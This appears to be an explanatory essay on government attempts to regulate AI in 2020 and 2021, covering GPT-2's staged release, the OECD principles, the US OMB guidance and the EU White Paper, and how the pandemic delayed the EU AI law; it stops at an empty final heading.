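# Government Regulation of Frontier AI in 2020 and 2021, Before ChatGPT

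## AI and AI policy at the start of 2020

Governments made their first serious attempts to write binding rules for artificial intelligence in 2020 and 2021, the last two full years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Commission proposed a general AI law, China wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, and the United States mostly issued guidance to its existing regulators. Nearly all of this work concerned particular uses of AI, such as hiring, policing or the ranking of videos. At the end of 2021, the laboratories that built the most capable general models had almost no new legal duties. Much of the reason was what officials were focused on at the start of 2020.

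### What officials meant by AI

In January 2020, officials who talked about regulating AI usually meant software that made or influenced decisions about people, such as camera systems that matched passers-by against a police watchlist, programs that scored job applicants, feeds that picked the next video, and self-driving cars. Each system did one job and had an operator whom a regulator could find. The harms, such as a wrongful arrest, a rejected application or a crash, were easy to foresee.

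Politicians focused on much the same issues. In May 2019, San Francisco had barred its city departments from using face recognition. Lipstaite and Clauser (2020), in *AI Regulation Takes Shape*, an outlook from the consultancy Access Partnership, expected American courts to hear cases on discriminatory hiring software. They counted about a dozen bills in Congress against deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, recordings or videos. They also described two privacy bills. One, from the left, included a right to human review of automated decisions, and the other, from the right, would have let users choose a version of a service without personalisation. Legal Futures reported that the experts advising the European Commission worried about the scoring of citizens and about weapons that choose their own targets.

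Export controls differed from other AI policy because they applied to the technology itself, whatever the buyer wanted it for. In November 2018, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, had raised the possibility of limits on "emerging" technologies, with AI among more than a dozen categories. These limits were meant to keep American know-how from foreign rivals, especially China, and imposed no requirements on how a laboratory built or tested a model at home.

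### GPT-2 and its staged release

GPT-2, the best-known general model at the time, fitted none of these descriptions. It is a large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. *Better language models and their implications*, posted by OpenAI on 14 February 2019, described how the San Francisco laboratory had trained it on 8 million web pages for a single task, guessing the next word. The model could continue almost any opening with a page or more of fluent prose. It also had some ability to summarise, translate and answer questions, without training for those tasks.

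It did all this unreliably. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It scored 70.7 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7 percent, and people score above 92 percent.

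OpenAI withheld the full model anyway, because its staff feared fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. They published only a small version and admitted that they were not sure this was the right decision. In May they adopted a plan called staged release, which was to publish larger versions over time and study how people used them between releases. OpenAI's August follow-up listed versions with 124 million parameters (the values that training adjusts) in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

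Outside partners did some of the research in the meantime. In one Cornell experiment, 72 percent of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected among the model's samples. In a later Cornell survey, respondents rated the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10 and the next smaller model's at 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, including white supremacist and jihadist material. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate the company judged too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

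It is hard to say how much the nine months of staged release achieved. The lack of observed misuse offers little reassurance, since OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build a copy of GPT-2. By August its staff had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, larger language models than GPT-2 were available. However, the start-up Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had followed OpenAI's example and adopted staged release for their own models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a later survey of release methods, recorded both a dispute over the tactic and continuing support for it.

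The most important fact for the history of regulation is that OpenAI itself chose the model sizes, release dates and partners. It testified in Congress in June 2019 about synthetic media, including text, but no law required it to ask anyone before a release or to report anything afterwards. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford study, raised the idea of a neutral board, or federal auditors, to oversee staged releases and decide who gets early access. No government set up such a board in 2020 or 2021.

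### "Frontier AI", a later term

People now call models like these frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. The phrase became common in policy only in 2023. In July of that year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in November the British government held an international summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. In January 2020, officials had no settled term for such models. The Stanford study introduced "foundation model" in August 2021 for a model trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks, and EU negotiators adopted "general-purpose AI system" later still.

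The term "frontier AI" is applied to 2020 and 2021 in hindsight. It refers to GPT-2 and its larger contemporaries at the start of the period and, from the middle of 2020, to GPT-3, OpenAI's far bigger successor to GPT-2. The term dates from 2023, so the fair test of an earlier rule is whether it would have covered the developer of such a model under any name.

### Soft law and binding law

Most of what governments had produced by January 2020 was soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and standards that are not legally enforceable on their own. The leading example was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted on 22 May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles: AI should benefit people and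 the planet; it should respect human rights, democracy and fairness; people should be able to find out when they are dealing with an AI system and to challenge its decisions about them; AI systems should work safely and securely for as long as they are in use; and whoever builds or runs them should answer for how they work.

By early 2020, the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence had 44 adherents: all 36 OECD members at the time and eight other countries, including Brazil and Ukraine. Leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, had welcomed principles drawn from it in June 2019. The OECD chose to issue a Recommendation, which creates a political expectation but no legal obligation, rather than a Decision, which would have bound its members.

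The OECD principles defined an AI system as one that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of goals that humans set, which suggests the drafters were not thinking of text generators. GPT-2 arguably qualified because it predicts words, but writing text does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. The OECD added "content" to the list in November 2023 to make clear that the principles cover generative AI. In May 2024 it added a passage on risks from uses outside a system's intended purpose, an omission in the earlier text that matters a good deal for a model with no particular purpose. OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU.

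The EU also had soft law. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the Commission, presented guidelines after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments on the first draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Organisations tested a checklist based on these requirements until 1 December 2019, and the group finished it in July 2020. Developers can use the checklist to assess their own systems, but they don't have to.

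The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a binding law that has applied since May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover for companies that mishandle personal data. In April 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke proposed a binding US law on automated decisions, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Under it the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, would have required large companies to check their high-risk decision systems for bias, inaccuracy and threats to privacy. The bill died without a vote, and later versions have not passed either. It would have covered systems used for decisions that affect consumers. A text generator would not have met that condition until a company used it for a task such as assessing loan applications or CVs, and the bill would then have applied mainly to that company.

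### One law for AI, or a regulator for each field

A government that wants binding rules must still decide whether to regulate AI by sector or horizontally. Under sector-based regulation, existing regulators each deal with AI in their own field. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews software that reads medical scans much as it reviews other medical devices. Horizontal regulation applies one set of rules to AI across the whole economy, just as the GDPR covers personal data whether a hospital or a shop holds them.

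The United States had leaned towards regulating AI sector by sector. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on 11 February 2019. The Federal Register published it on 14 February, coincidentally the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, but the order had little bearing on such a model. It mainly covers research, standards, a skilled workforce, public trust and America's lead over its rivals. For its own purposes, it defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI".

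Section 6 of Executive Order 13859 covered regulation. It gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, 180 days to advise agencies on how to approach AI in their fields and to consider ways to reduce barriers to its use. Agencies with regulatory powers would then have another 180 days to review their existing powers over "applications of AI" and submit plans. The order gave agencies no new powers, and no agency was clearly responsible for a model without a specific application. The first deadline fell in August 2019, but the White House didn't publish a draft of the guidance until January 2020. The order remained in effect after the administration ended. The AGORA database, in its entry *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (EO 13859)*, still lists it as enacted and classes it as applying mainly to the government.

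In *A Union that strives for more*, her programme as a candidate for president of the European Commission in July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen (2019) promised to "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. She set the same deadline for a climate plan, a minimum wage instrument and pay transparency measures. City AM, in *Ursula von der Leyen pledges action on artificial intelligence*, reported the AI pledge again in November, on the day the European Parliament approved her Commission by 461 votes to 157. She took office on 1 December, so the deadline fell in early March 2020.

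The Commission proposes EU legislation, but the Parliament and the member states must agree to it, which usually takes years. Von der Leyen had promised only a draft within her first 100 days, and even that was ambitious. Around the turn of the year, according to Lipstaite and Clauser, the Commission had not decided whether to propose horizontal rules or start with a few sectors. Thierry Breton, the new commissioner for the internal market, warned that there might be no AI regulation in the first 100 days and added that he would not be "the voice of regulation on AI". On 19 February 2020, the law firm Hunton reported, the Commission published a White Paper, which is a consultation document. The draft law followed in April 2021, more than a year after von der Leyen's deadline, but she had committed the Commission to legislating, which the ethics guidelines had not.

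Lipstaite and Clauser illustrate the difficulty with horizontal rules by asking whether a self-driving car should face the same scrutiny as an add-on that sorts a company's invoices. The usual answer is a risk-based approach, in which the law sets duties according to how much harm a use of AI could do. The maker of the car's software must test it, keep records and provide for human control, while the maker of the invoicing tool has little or nothing to do. This is sensible for cars and invoices, but the regulator has to know the use before it can know the duties. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word, and the uses it listed for such systems ranged from writing assistants and translation to spam. It was unclear which risk class such a system would belong to, and nobody drafting rules in January 2020 had much reason to consider the question.

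### Strategies everywhere, laws almost nowhere

The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) lists 26 national or regional AI strategies by the end of 2019, beginning with Canada's in 2017. These were mostly plans to promote AI. Germany set aside €3 billion up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022. China aimed to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and South Korea intended to streamline its regulations to help the industry. The strategies often mentioned ethics, usually as a topic for research or for a committee.

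Privacy, consumer protection and discrimination laws applied to companies whether they used algorithms or people to do the work. Laws written specifically for AI were rare and narrow. An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2020 requires employers that want to use AI to analyse applicants' video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the system works and get their consent. San Francisco's face recognition ban applied only to the city's own departments. Neither law applied to the recent release of the full GPT-2 model by OpenAI, which had its offices in San Francisco.

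## The first American and European proposals, January to June 2020

In early 2020, the White House and the European Commission published their first plans for regulating AI in the private sector, about six weeks apart. The White House wrote to federal agencies, mainly to limit the rules they might make. The Commission asked the public what a new law should contain. Both tried to match the amount of regulation to the risk of each use of AI.

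### The White House guidance

Executive Order 13859 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to advise agencies on AI by August 2019. OMB's draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), is dated 7 January 2020. OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) invited public comments until 13 March. On 17 November, more than a year after the deadline in the order, OMB issued the final version as memorandum M-21-06.

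The guidance covers AI developed or used outside the federal government, and it places no duties on companies. It would affect a company only if it led an agency to make, change or abandon a rule.

OMB's central instruction was that agencies should avoid any action, regulatory or otherwise, that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Under this wording, an agency could still issue a rule that slowed an industry but prevented a greater harm. It first had to identify a problem, check whether existing federal, state or local law already dealt with it, estimate the rule's effect on innovation, and compare the AI system with whatever it would replace. For example, an agency worried about software that reads X-rays would have to ask whether the software made more mistakes than radiologists do, and what patients would lose without it. OMB also suggested that agencies could sometimes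 use their powers against state laws that were burdensome or inconsistent with one another.

Ten principles were to guide agencies whenever they considered a rule or an alternative to one:

1. Public trust. People will not adopt AI that they distrust, so agencies should promote reliable systems. Rules that prevent accidents or protect privacy can help.
2. Public participation. Agencies should let the public comment at every stage of rule-making, especially where AI uses information about individuals.
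3. Scientific integrity and information quality. Agencies should rely on good evidence and be open about an application's strengths, weaknesses and proper uses.
4. Risk assessment and management. Agencies should decide which risks are acceptable, since it is not necessary to remove every foreseeable one.
5. Benefits and costs. The calculation should include who gains and who loses, and what it would cost not to use AI.
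6. Flexibility. Agencies should set goals for performance and avoid prescribing technical designs, which would soon be out of date.
7. Fairness and non-discrimination. Agencies should ask whether an application discriminates, and also whether it discriminates less than the process it replaces.
8. Disclosure and transparency. People may need to know when they are dealing with AI, but agencies should first check whether existing law is enough.
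9. Safety and security. Agencies should encourage developers to think about safety from design to operation and to protect their systems and data from attack.
10. Interagency coordination. Agencies should share what they learn and keep their policies consistent.

Most of these principles would apply equally well to rules on pesticides or lorries. OMB acknowledged that many AI applications raise no new issues and that the principles reflect long-standing federal practice. The fourth and fifth principles draw on a 1993 executive order that already told agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules.

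An agency that decided against a new rule could do nothing or choose a milder measure. The draft suggested guidance for a particular sector, pilot programmes, and voluntary standards written by industry and others. In a pilot programme, an agency might exempt a company from an existing rule for a trial and use the results to decide whether the rule still made sense. The final version added voluntary frameworks, such as guides to managing risk. It also suggested ways to make AI easier to develop, including better access to government data.

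OMB made other changes after the consultation, some favoring regulation and others limiting it. In the final text, OMB concedes that narrow, evidence-based rules could help American companies compete, and it adds public health, safety and security to the risks agencies must consider. It also says that regulations should presumably permit any application that lowers the overall level of risk, and it warns against mandates that would harm innovation.

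### Five published plans

Agencies with regulatory powers had to respond with plans by 17 May 2021, almost four months into Joe Biden's presidency. OMB gave them a template for listing the laws that let them regulate AI, the information about AI that they collected from companies, any legal limits on sharing that information, the regulatory barriers that outsiders had pointed out, and any rules they were considering. Each agency then had to post its plan on its website.

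For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), the Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for the agencies' plans in October and November 2022. They checked the web addresses that OMB had prescribed, the agencies' sites and the government's AI library, and ran general web searches. They found plans from five of 41 agencies: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Agency for International Development. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the safety of cars and aircraft, had published no plan, and neither had the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, or Housing and Urban Development.

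The figure of 41 is an estimate because neither the order nor the memorandum named the agencies that had to take part, and the researchers got no answer when they asked for a list. Some agencies may also have sent OMB a plan without posting it, though they were required to post it.

The five plans varied widely. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. Health and Human Services identified 11 relevant statutes, more than 32 active collections of AI-related information, 12 priority uses, ten barriers and four planned regulatory actions. Lawrence and colleagues attribute this detail to work the department had already done, including the Food and Drug Administration's action plan for medical devices that use AI. They suspect that other agencies lacked expertise, staff and committed leaders, and that vague instructions made the problem worse.

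The guidance, M-21-06, then received little attention and seems to have fallen out of use without a successor. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) explains that OMB's main AI memoranda, issued in March 2024 and April 2025, concern the government's own use of AI. They require agencies to manage the risks of sensitive uses, such as access to benefits, or to stop using the system. The 2025 memorandum revoked and replaced the 2024 one, which had a different subject from M-21-06. Outside observers also turned to agencies' own use of AI. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) examined whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and made plans for their AI.

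### The Commission's White Paper

On 19 February 2020, while American agencies and companies were still commenting on the OMB draft, the European Commission published its White Paper. One part proposed money for research, skills and computing, and the other sketched a possible law.

The Commission gave three main reasons for legislating, including its belief that a lack of trust was slowing the adoption of AI and its fear that member states would regulate it differently. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended five levels of regulation, from no rules for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. Denmark was testing a data ethics seal, and Malta had introduced voluntary certification.

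The third reason was that existing law had gaps. General EU safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. It also focused on the moment of sale, although a software update could change how a product worked years later. If a system's reasoning was opaque, a victim of discrimination might be unable to prove that anyone had broken the law.

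New duties would apply only to high-risk AI. An application would normally be high-risk if it met two conditions. First, it had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely. The law would list these sectors in full, and the Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts. Second, the particular use had to be risky, for example because it could cause death, injury or serious damage, had legal effects on a person or company, or had effects that people could not reasonably avoid.

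If a hospital buys one program to look for tumours in scans and another to schedule appointments, both meet the first condition because healthcare is on the list. The scan reader also meets the second, since a missed tumour can kill a patient, so it is high-risk. The Commission itself gave appointment scheduling as an example of a use that is not high-risk. If the scheduler fails, patients may wait or turn up on the wrong day, but the Commission thought this would not normally justify legislation.

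EU law already treated software as a medical device if its maker intended it for medical purposes, and those rules would remain in force alongside any new ones. The Commission was also still studying how the risks differ when AI advises a doctor, informs a patient directly, or carries out a medical task itself. The scheduler was only "normally" low-risk. If it also decided which patients were most urgent, a mistake could delay a cancer operation, and it would be hard to call that use low-risk.

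Some uses would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission named recruitment and other decisions affecting workers' rights, remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features), and other intrusive surveillance technologies. It said it might add uses that affect consumers. It promised a European debate on when, if ever, face recognition in public places could be justified, but did not propose a ban.

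### What high-risk AI would have to do

The maker of the tumour detector would have to train it on scans that covered the situations likely to arise in use and represented different groups of patients well enough to prevent unlawful discrimination. The company would keep records of the data and of how it had built and tested the program, and would sometimes have to keep the data itself. It would tell the hospital what the program was for, how accurate it was likely to be and when it might fail. The program would also have to give reproducible results and cope with errors and attacks.

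The form of human oversight would depend on how the system was used. In the Commission's examples, a person would have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it took effect, someone refused a credit card by a machine would have a right to human review, and a driverless car would have a stop button. A doctor might have to confirm each of the tumour detector's findings. Remote biometric identification would face further requirements.

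Before a high-risk system went on sale, it would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it met the legal requirements. This could involve testing, inspection or certification, and examiners might look at the algorithm and the training data. Where an EU procedure already existed, as for many products, the new checks would become part of it. A system that kept learning might need several assessments over its lifetime. Any system that failed because of its data might have to be retrained. National authorities would also monitor systems after sale.

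The Commission wanted to assign each duty to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, which might be the developer at one stage and the user at another. Foreign companies that offered AI products or services in the EU would have the same duties as European ones.

For AI that was not high-risk, such as an ordinary appointment scheduler, the Commission suggested a voluntary label. A company could use the label to advertise that it met the high-risk requirements, or a similar set written for the label, but those requirements would become binding once it chose to do so. Existing laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection would apply to all AI, regardless of risk class or label.

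### The public's answers

The European Commission's consultation on its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) asked about support for AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. The Commission extended the deadline to 14 June 2020 because of the pandemic. *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (Wahl, 2020) put the number of contributions at more than 1,250. The Commission's final count was 1,215 questionnaire responses: 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society groups, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities, and 72 from others.

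Respondents worried most about fundamental rights. According to the Commission's results, 90 percent called possible breaches of those rights an important or very important concern, and 87 percent said the same of discrimination. Only 3 percent thought existing law was fully sufficient, while 42 percent wanted a new law on AI and another 33 percent thought existing laws might need changes. Respondents had chosen to take part, so the percentages are weak evidence of what Europeans in general believed. They did show the Commission that legislation would have support from outside the institution, including from some of the businesses that replied.

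Respondents agreed less about how widely a law should apply. About 43 percent wanted to limit compulsory requirements to high-risk applications, and 30 percent had doubts about doing so. SHERPA, a research project on the ethics of AI, told the Commission that AI could endanger safety, breach fundamental rights and change the distribution of wealth and power. It also had concerns about the proposed method for identifying high-risk applications.

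### Two approaches to uncertainty

The main difference between the plans was who had to act first. Under the American guidance, a program that ranks job applicants could go on sale without any new check, subject to existing law. An agency that wanted a special rule would have to show that the rule was worth its cost. Under the White Paper, the same program would automatically be high-risk, and someone would have to show that it met the requirements before it went on sale.

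Both approaches can fail. If American officials lack evidence or staff, a harmful program can stay on the market for years while they build a case. If European officials wrongly put a use on the list, a useful program arrives late or not at all, and a small company may not be able to afford the paperwork. OMB was clearly more worried about losing the benefits of AI, while the Commission was more worried about losing the public's trust.

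The two plans still had much in common. Both were risk-based and relied heavily on existing regulators and technical standards. OMB called conformity assessment "essential" to flexible regulation in some cases. The Commission proposed no new duties for AI outside the high-risk class, so a European company making invoicing software would probably have noticed little difference between the two plans.

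Critics of the American draft thought OMB had made regulation too difficult. Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a lawyer's commentary, accepted that policy should spread the benefits of AI widely and that agencies should weigh costs and benefits, but objected to an instruction that agencies consider new regulation only after deciding that it was necessary. Taken literally, the instruction is circular, because an agency can hardly decide that a rule is necessary without considering one.

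Business was friendlier, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the administration's leadership on AI in its comments on the AI regulatory guidance (2020). The best defence of OMB is that it told agencies to consider discrimination, privacy and safety, and left existing laws in place. Comparing an imperfect machine with the imperfect people it replaces is also reasonable, but the comparison needs evidence, and agencies would have to know a good deal about AI to make it. The audit suggests that few were ready. Health and Human Services planned four regulatory actions, so the guidance did not stop a well-prepared agency from regulating, but it did little to prepare the others.

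Critics of the White Paper thought its test was too crude. High-risk applications would have faced the full set of requirements, and all others would have had no new duties. Germany's five levels would have allowed requirements in between. The sector list could also miss dangerous uses. For example, the White Paper's discussion of high-risk AI includes a refused credit card, but finance is not among the sectors the Commission suggested. In its fuller recommendations, SHERPA (2020) urged the Commission to make protection from harm the primary objective and to use the word "trust" carefully.

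The Commission answered that companies needed a test they could understand. A short list of sectors would give them legal certainty and spare most small firms any new burden. Periodic reviews could add sectors, and the exceptions for recruitment and biometric identification would cover some of the obvious omissions. This is a fair argument for having a list, but a weaker one for starting with sectors, because any harm to people would come from how the AI was used. In its legislative proposal of April 2021, the Commission replaced the two-part test with more risk levels and a list of specific uses.

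### A model with no fixed use

GPT-2 fitted neither plan well. OMB's guidance focused on "narrow" AI, which it described as learning to perform specialised or domain-specific tasks. The January draft explicitly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, a more theoretical category of systems that might be conscious, could match or outperform people at a wide variety of tasks, or could improve their own general abilities to around the human level or beyond. GPT-2 fell somewhere between the two descriptions because it could do more than one specialised task, but did most of them much worse than a person.

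OMB removed the exclusion from the final memorandum but kept the focus on narrow AI. OpenAI had released GPT-3 by then, and the memorandum gave agencies no clearer guidance on how to handle it. No agency yet regulated such a model itself, though an agency could regulate a medical or financial product built on one if the product fell within its field.

In the final memorandum's appendix on rule-making, OMB warned that a system might pursue its goals in ways people had not originally intended. For higher-risk applications, it told agencies to consider what methods were available to control a system's capabilities when it made an error. These concerns are also serious for general models and would fit in a much later document on frontier AI, but OMB raised them as points for an agency to consider when assessing an application.

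The White Paper had a similar gap. A model that only predicts the next word is not tied to a sector or a particular use, so it could not meet either condition of the high-risk test. OpenAI could have offered GPT-2 in Europe without a conformity assessment, as long as it did not offer the model for one of the listed purposes. It might have applied for the voluntary label, but GPT-2 had no specified purpose, so it is hard to see how anyone would have assessed its accuracy "in achieving the specified purpose".

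If a company had used GPT-2 to build a program that gave patients medical advice, that program would very likely have been high-risk under the White Paper. The Commission wanted each duty to go to whoever was best placed to meet it, so OpenAI could, in theory, have had duties too, but the White Paper did not settle how this would work. The company could have tested its finished program and put a doctor in charge of it, but it would have needed OpenAI's help to document how OpenAI had chosen the 8 million web pages used to train the model.

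## How the pandemic changed the AI agenda

Governments had only just begun to ask how they should regulate AI when the pandemic started, and for months most of them had more urgent work. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, three weeks after the Commission published its White Paper. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, the last day for comments on OMB's draft guidance.

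The pandemic delayed the EU's AI law and drew ministers and regulators into arguments over contact-tracing apps, health misinformation and phone-location data. It also gave governments a reason to spend more on digital technology, and in England it led to a scandal over an algorithm that graded school-leavers. The available counts of bills, laws and debates mostly suggest that AI stayed on the agenda in 2020, though they are less precise than they appear.

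### The European timetable

Before the pandemic, the European Commission planned to propose its AI law in the fourth quarter of 2020. *Annex I* to the work programme it adopted on 29 January 2020 lists the law as a legislative "follow-up to the White Paper", covering safety, liability, fundamental rights and data. The *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020*, dated 27 May 2020, moved the proposal to the first quarter of 2021. The Commission published the draft on 21 April 2021.

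The best single estimate of how much time the EU lost is probably about four months. The Commission had planned to publish its draft AI law in the fourth quarter of 2020, the same quarter as its draft of the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. It published the Digital Services Act draft on schedule, on 15 December, 127 days before the AI draft. The AI draft's delay was 202 days if measured from the start of the quarter, 1 October, and 111 days if measured from the end, 31 December. The Commission also missed its revised deadline for the AI draft by three weeks.

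Little of the delay came from the public consultation on the White Paper, which was originally due to close on 19 May. Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* (2020) reported that month that the Commission had extended it for a second time, to 14 June, a total extension of 26 days. If officials had then taken as long as planned, a draft due on 31 December would have appeared by 26 January, so the extensions do not explain the remaining 85 days.

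The European Commission's *Commission Work Programme 2021* (2020), published in October, promised to deliver initiatives from 2020 that were "postponed due to the pandemic" and referred readers to the May revision for the list. This is fairly direct evidence that the pandemic caused the delay, but it doesn't explain why the Commission delayed AI and not other laws. The Commission kept its dates for the Digital Services Act, a review of cybersecurity rules and a proposal on crypto-assets, but it postponed AI along with common phone chargers and mobile roaming.

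The Commission published its draft Digital Services Act before its draft AI law, although the Digital Services Act was not obviously further along. The consultation on digital services opened in June 2020, the month the AI consultation closed. So the pandemic forced the Commission to choose among its digital plans, and it put platforms ahead of AI.

By January 2020, the European Commission was already planning to miss its promised 100-day deadline for legislation by seven to ten months, so the pandemic also can't excuse that broken promise. The draft came more than 13 months late, and the pandemic accounts for at most about half of that delay.

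The draft of April 2021 left out one part of the package, the rules on liability, which determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. The Commission did not propose these until September 2022, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The European Parliament kept working on AI during the pandemic. According to Agence Europe, members were preparing about a dozen reports on the subject, and the Legal Affairs Committee discussed three of them on 12 May. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted operators of high-risk systems to pay for damage even when they were not at fault, up to €10 million for a death and €2 million for property, and to carry insurance as car owners do. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish socialist, wanted outside checks on high-risk technologies under criteria set by a new EU agency. Most political groups questioned the need for an agency. The full Parliament adopted versions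 of all three reports that October.

Voss's draft list of high-risk systems, a good guide to what members had in mind, contained autonomous robots, self-driving cars, drones, automated traffic control and machines that clean public places. All of these can cause collisions. A language model could not do that kind of damage, and it would have been hard to identify its "deployer".

It seems unlikely that a draft published on time would have treated general models differently. OpenAI described GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, the day after the Commission revised its timetable, and opened it to selected customers on 11 June, three days before the consultation closed. Almost nobody who answered the consultation could have taken it into account. A draft in the last quarter of 2020, as originally planned, would still have come after GPT-3. The delay gave officials several more months to think about such models,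 but they still organised the draft around intended uses.

### Contact tracing, misinformation and phone data

In the spring of 2020, the most pressing question in European technology policy was how to use phones to warn people who had been near someone infected. Manual contact tracing was slow because health workers had to interview each patient and call everyone the patient remembered meeting. An app could automate some of this. Each phone sent out changing random codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stored the codes it received from nearby phones. When someone tested positive, the system compared codes and warned people whose phones had been close to that person's for long enough.

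The argument was about whether to compare records of contacts on each phone or centrally. Apple and Google, which make the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, built a tool that kept the records on each phone. France and some other countries preferred a central database, which epidemiologists could also use for research but which gave the state more information about who had met whom. Brookings' commentary *How COVID-19 is shaping European tech regulation* (June 2020) described how a growing number of European countries accepted the companies' design, while ministers from France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain complained in an open letter of "a missed opportunity" for cooperation.

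Governments also wanted to know whether people were obeying lockdowns. According to Brookings, EU member states rushed to collect phone metadata from telecom operators, such as which mast a phone had connected to. Brookings called this step unthinkable before the pandemic. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who shared responsibility for the AI law, personally asked operators for anonymised data in March. In April, the EU's data protection authorities issued joint guidelines on location data and contact-tracing apps.

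Health misinformation was the other new problem. Platforms promoted official advice and restricted posts and advertisements that contradicted it, but EU regulators complained that the platforms were not doing enough. The European Commission's priorities changed between its two lists for 2020. On this subject, the January list included only a general plan for protecting democracy, due in the fourth quarter. The May revision added a paper on disinformation, due by the end of June, and postponed the AI law.

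The European Commission counted more than 800 unplanned measures in 2020, which is good evidence that officials took on new tasks but weaker evidence that those tasks pushed AI aside. The measures ranged from border management to support for farmers and fishermen, and most had nothing to do with the people drafting AI rules. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many of those people changed jobs. Other digital work also continued. Brookings noted that competition officials were preparing charges against Amazon and opening investigations into Apple, and judged the Commission's digital agenda "intact" but "shifting slightly".

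Contact-tracing apps did not need AI, because they applied fixed rules about distance and time. Yet the dispute over them resembled a problem the White Paper had left open, that of products built on another company's model. A health ministry was responsible for its app, but Apple and Google decided what the app could do with a phone's Bluetooth signal. Governments ran into this difficulty with the apps within weeks, because they were the customers.

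### Money for a digital recovery

The pandemic also made technology more attractive to governments. Offices, schools and courts had suddenly moved online, and finance ministries wanted to spend recovery money on something that might raise growth later.

The EU responded with NextGenerationEU, a €750 billion recovery plan financed by joint borrowing. According to the European Commission, governments had to spend at least 20 percent of the plan's largest part, the Recovery and Resilience Facility, on digital projects and 37 percent on the green transition. EU leaders had agreed in July 2020 that the facility would provide €672.5 billion in grants and loans, so the digital minimum would be about €134 billion if governments used all the money. Broadband, training and online public services counted as digital, and the rule set no specific share for AI.

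Brookings expected economic needs to "partially crowd out the digital agenda". This was correct about the timetable in 2020, but by October the Commission was treating digital policy as part of the economic programme. It listed AI legislation for 2021 alongside a law on data sharing and a European digital identity. Governments that were about to subsidise digital technology also had more reason to worry about public distrust of AI. So the recovery probably helped the AI law survive the delay, although the Commission had never suggested dropping it.

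Other governments also acted in the hope of growth, and some loosened rules. On 24 April 2020, during Moscow's first lockdown, Russia passed a law for a five-year AI experiment in the city. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, the law allowed AI systems to process anonymised personal data for government and some businesses. Countries kept writing AI strategies. The index's 2021 edition counted 32 by December 2020, six more than at the end of 2019, with another 22 in preparation.

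American spending on AI also rose, but this is poor evidence that the pandemic had an effect. Stanford HAI put federal spending on civilian AI research at $1.53 billion in the 2021 fiscal year, about 2.7 times the 2018 figure, and spending on AI contracts at a record $1.97 billion in 2020. Both had been rising for years, and the 2020 fiscal year began in October 2019, before the pandemic.

### England's exam grades

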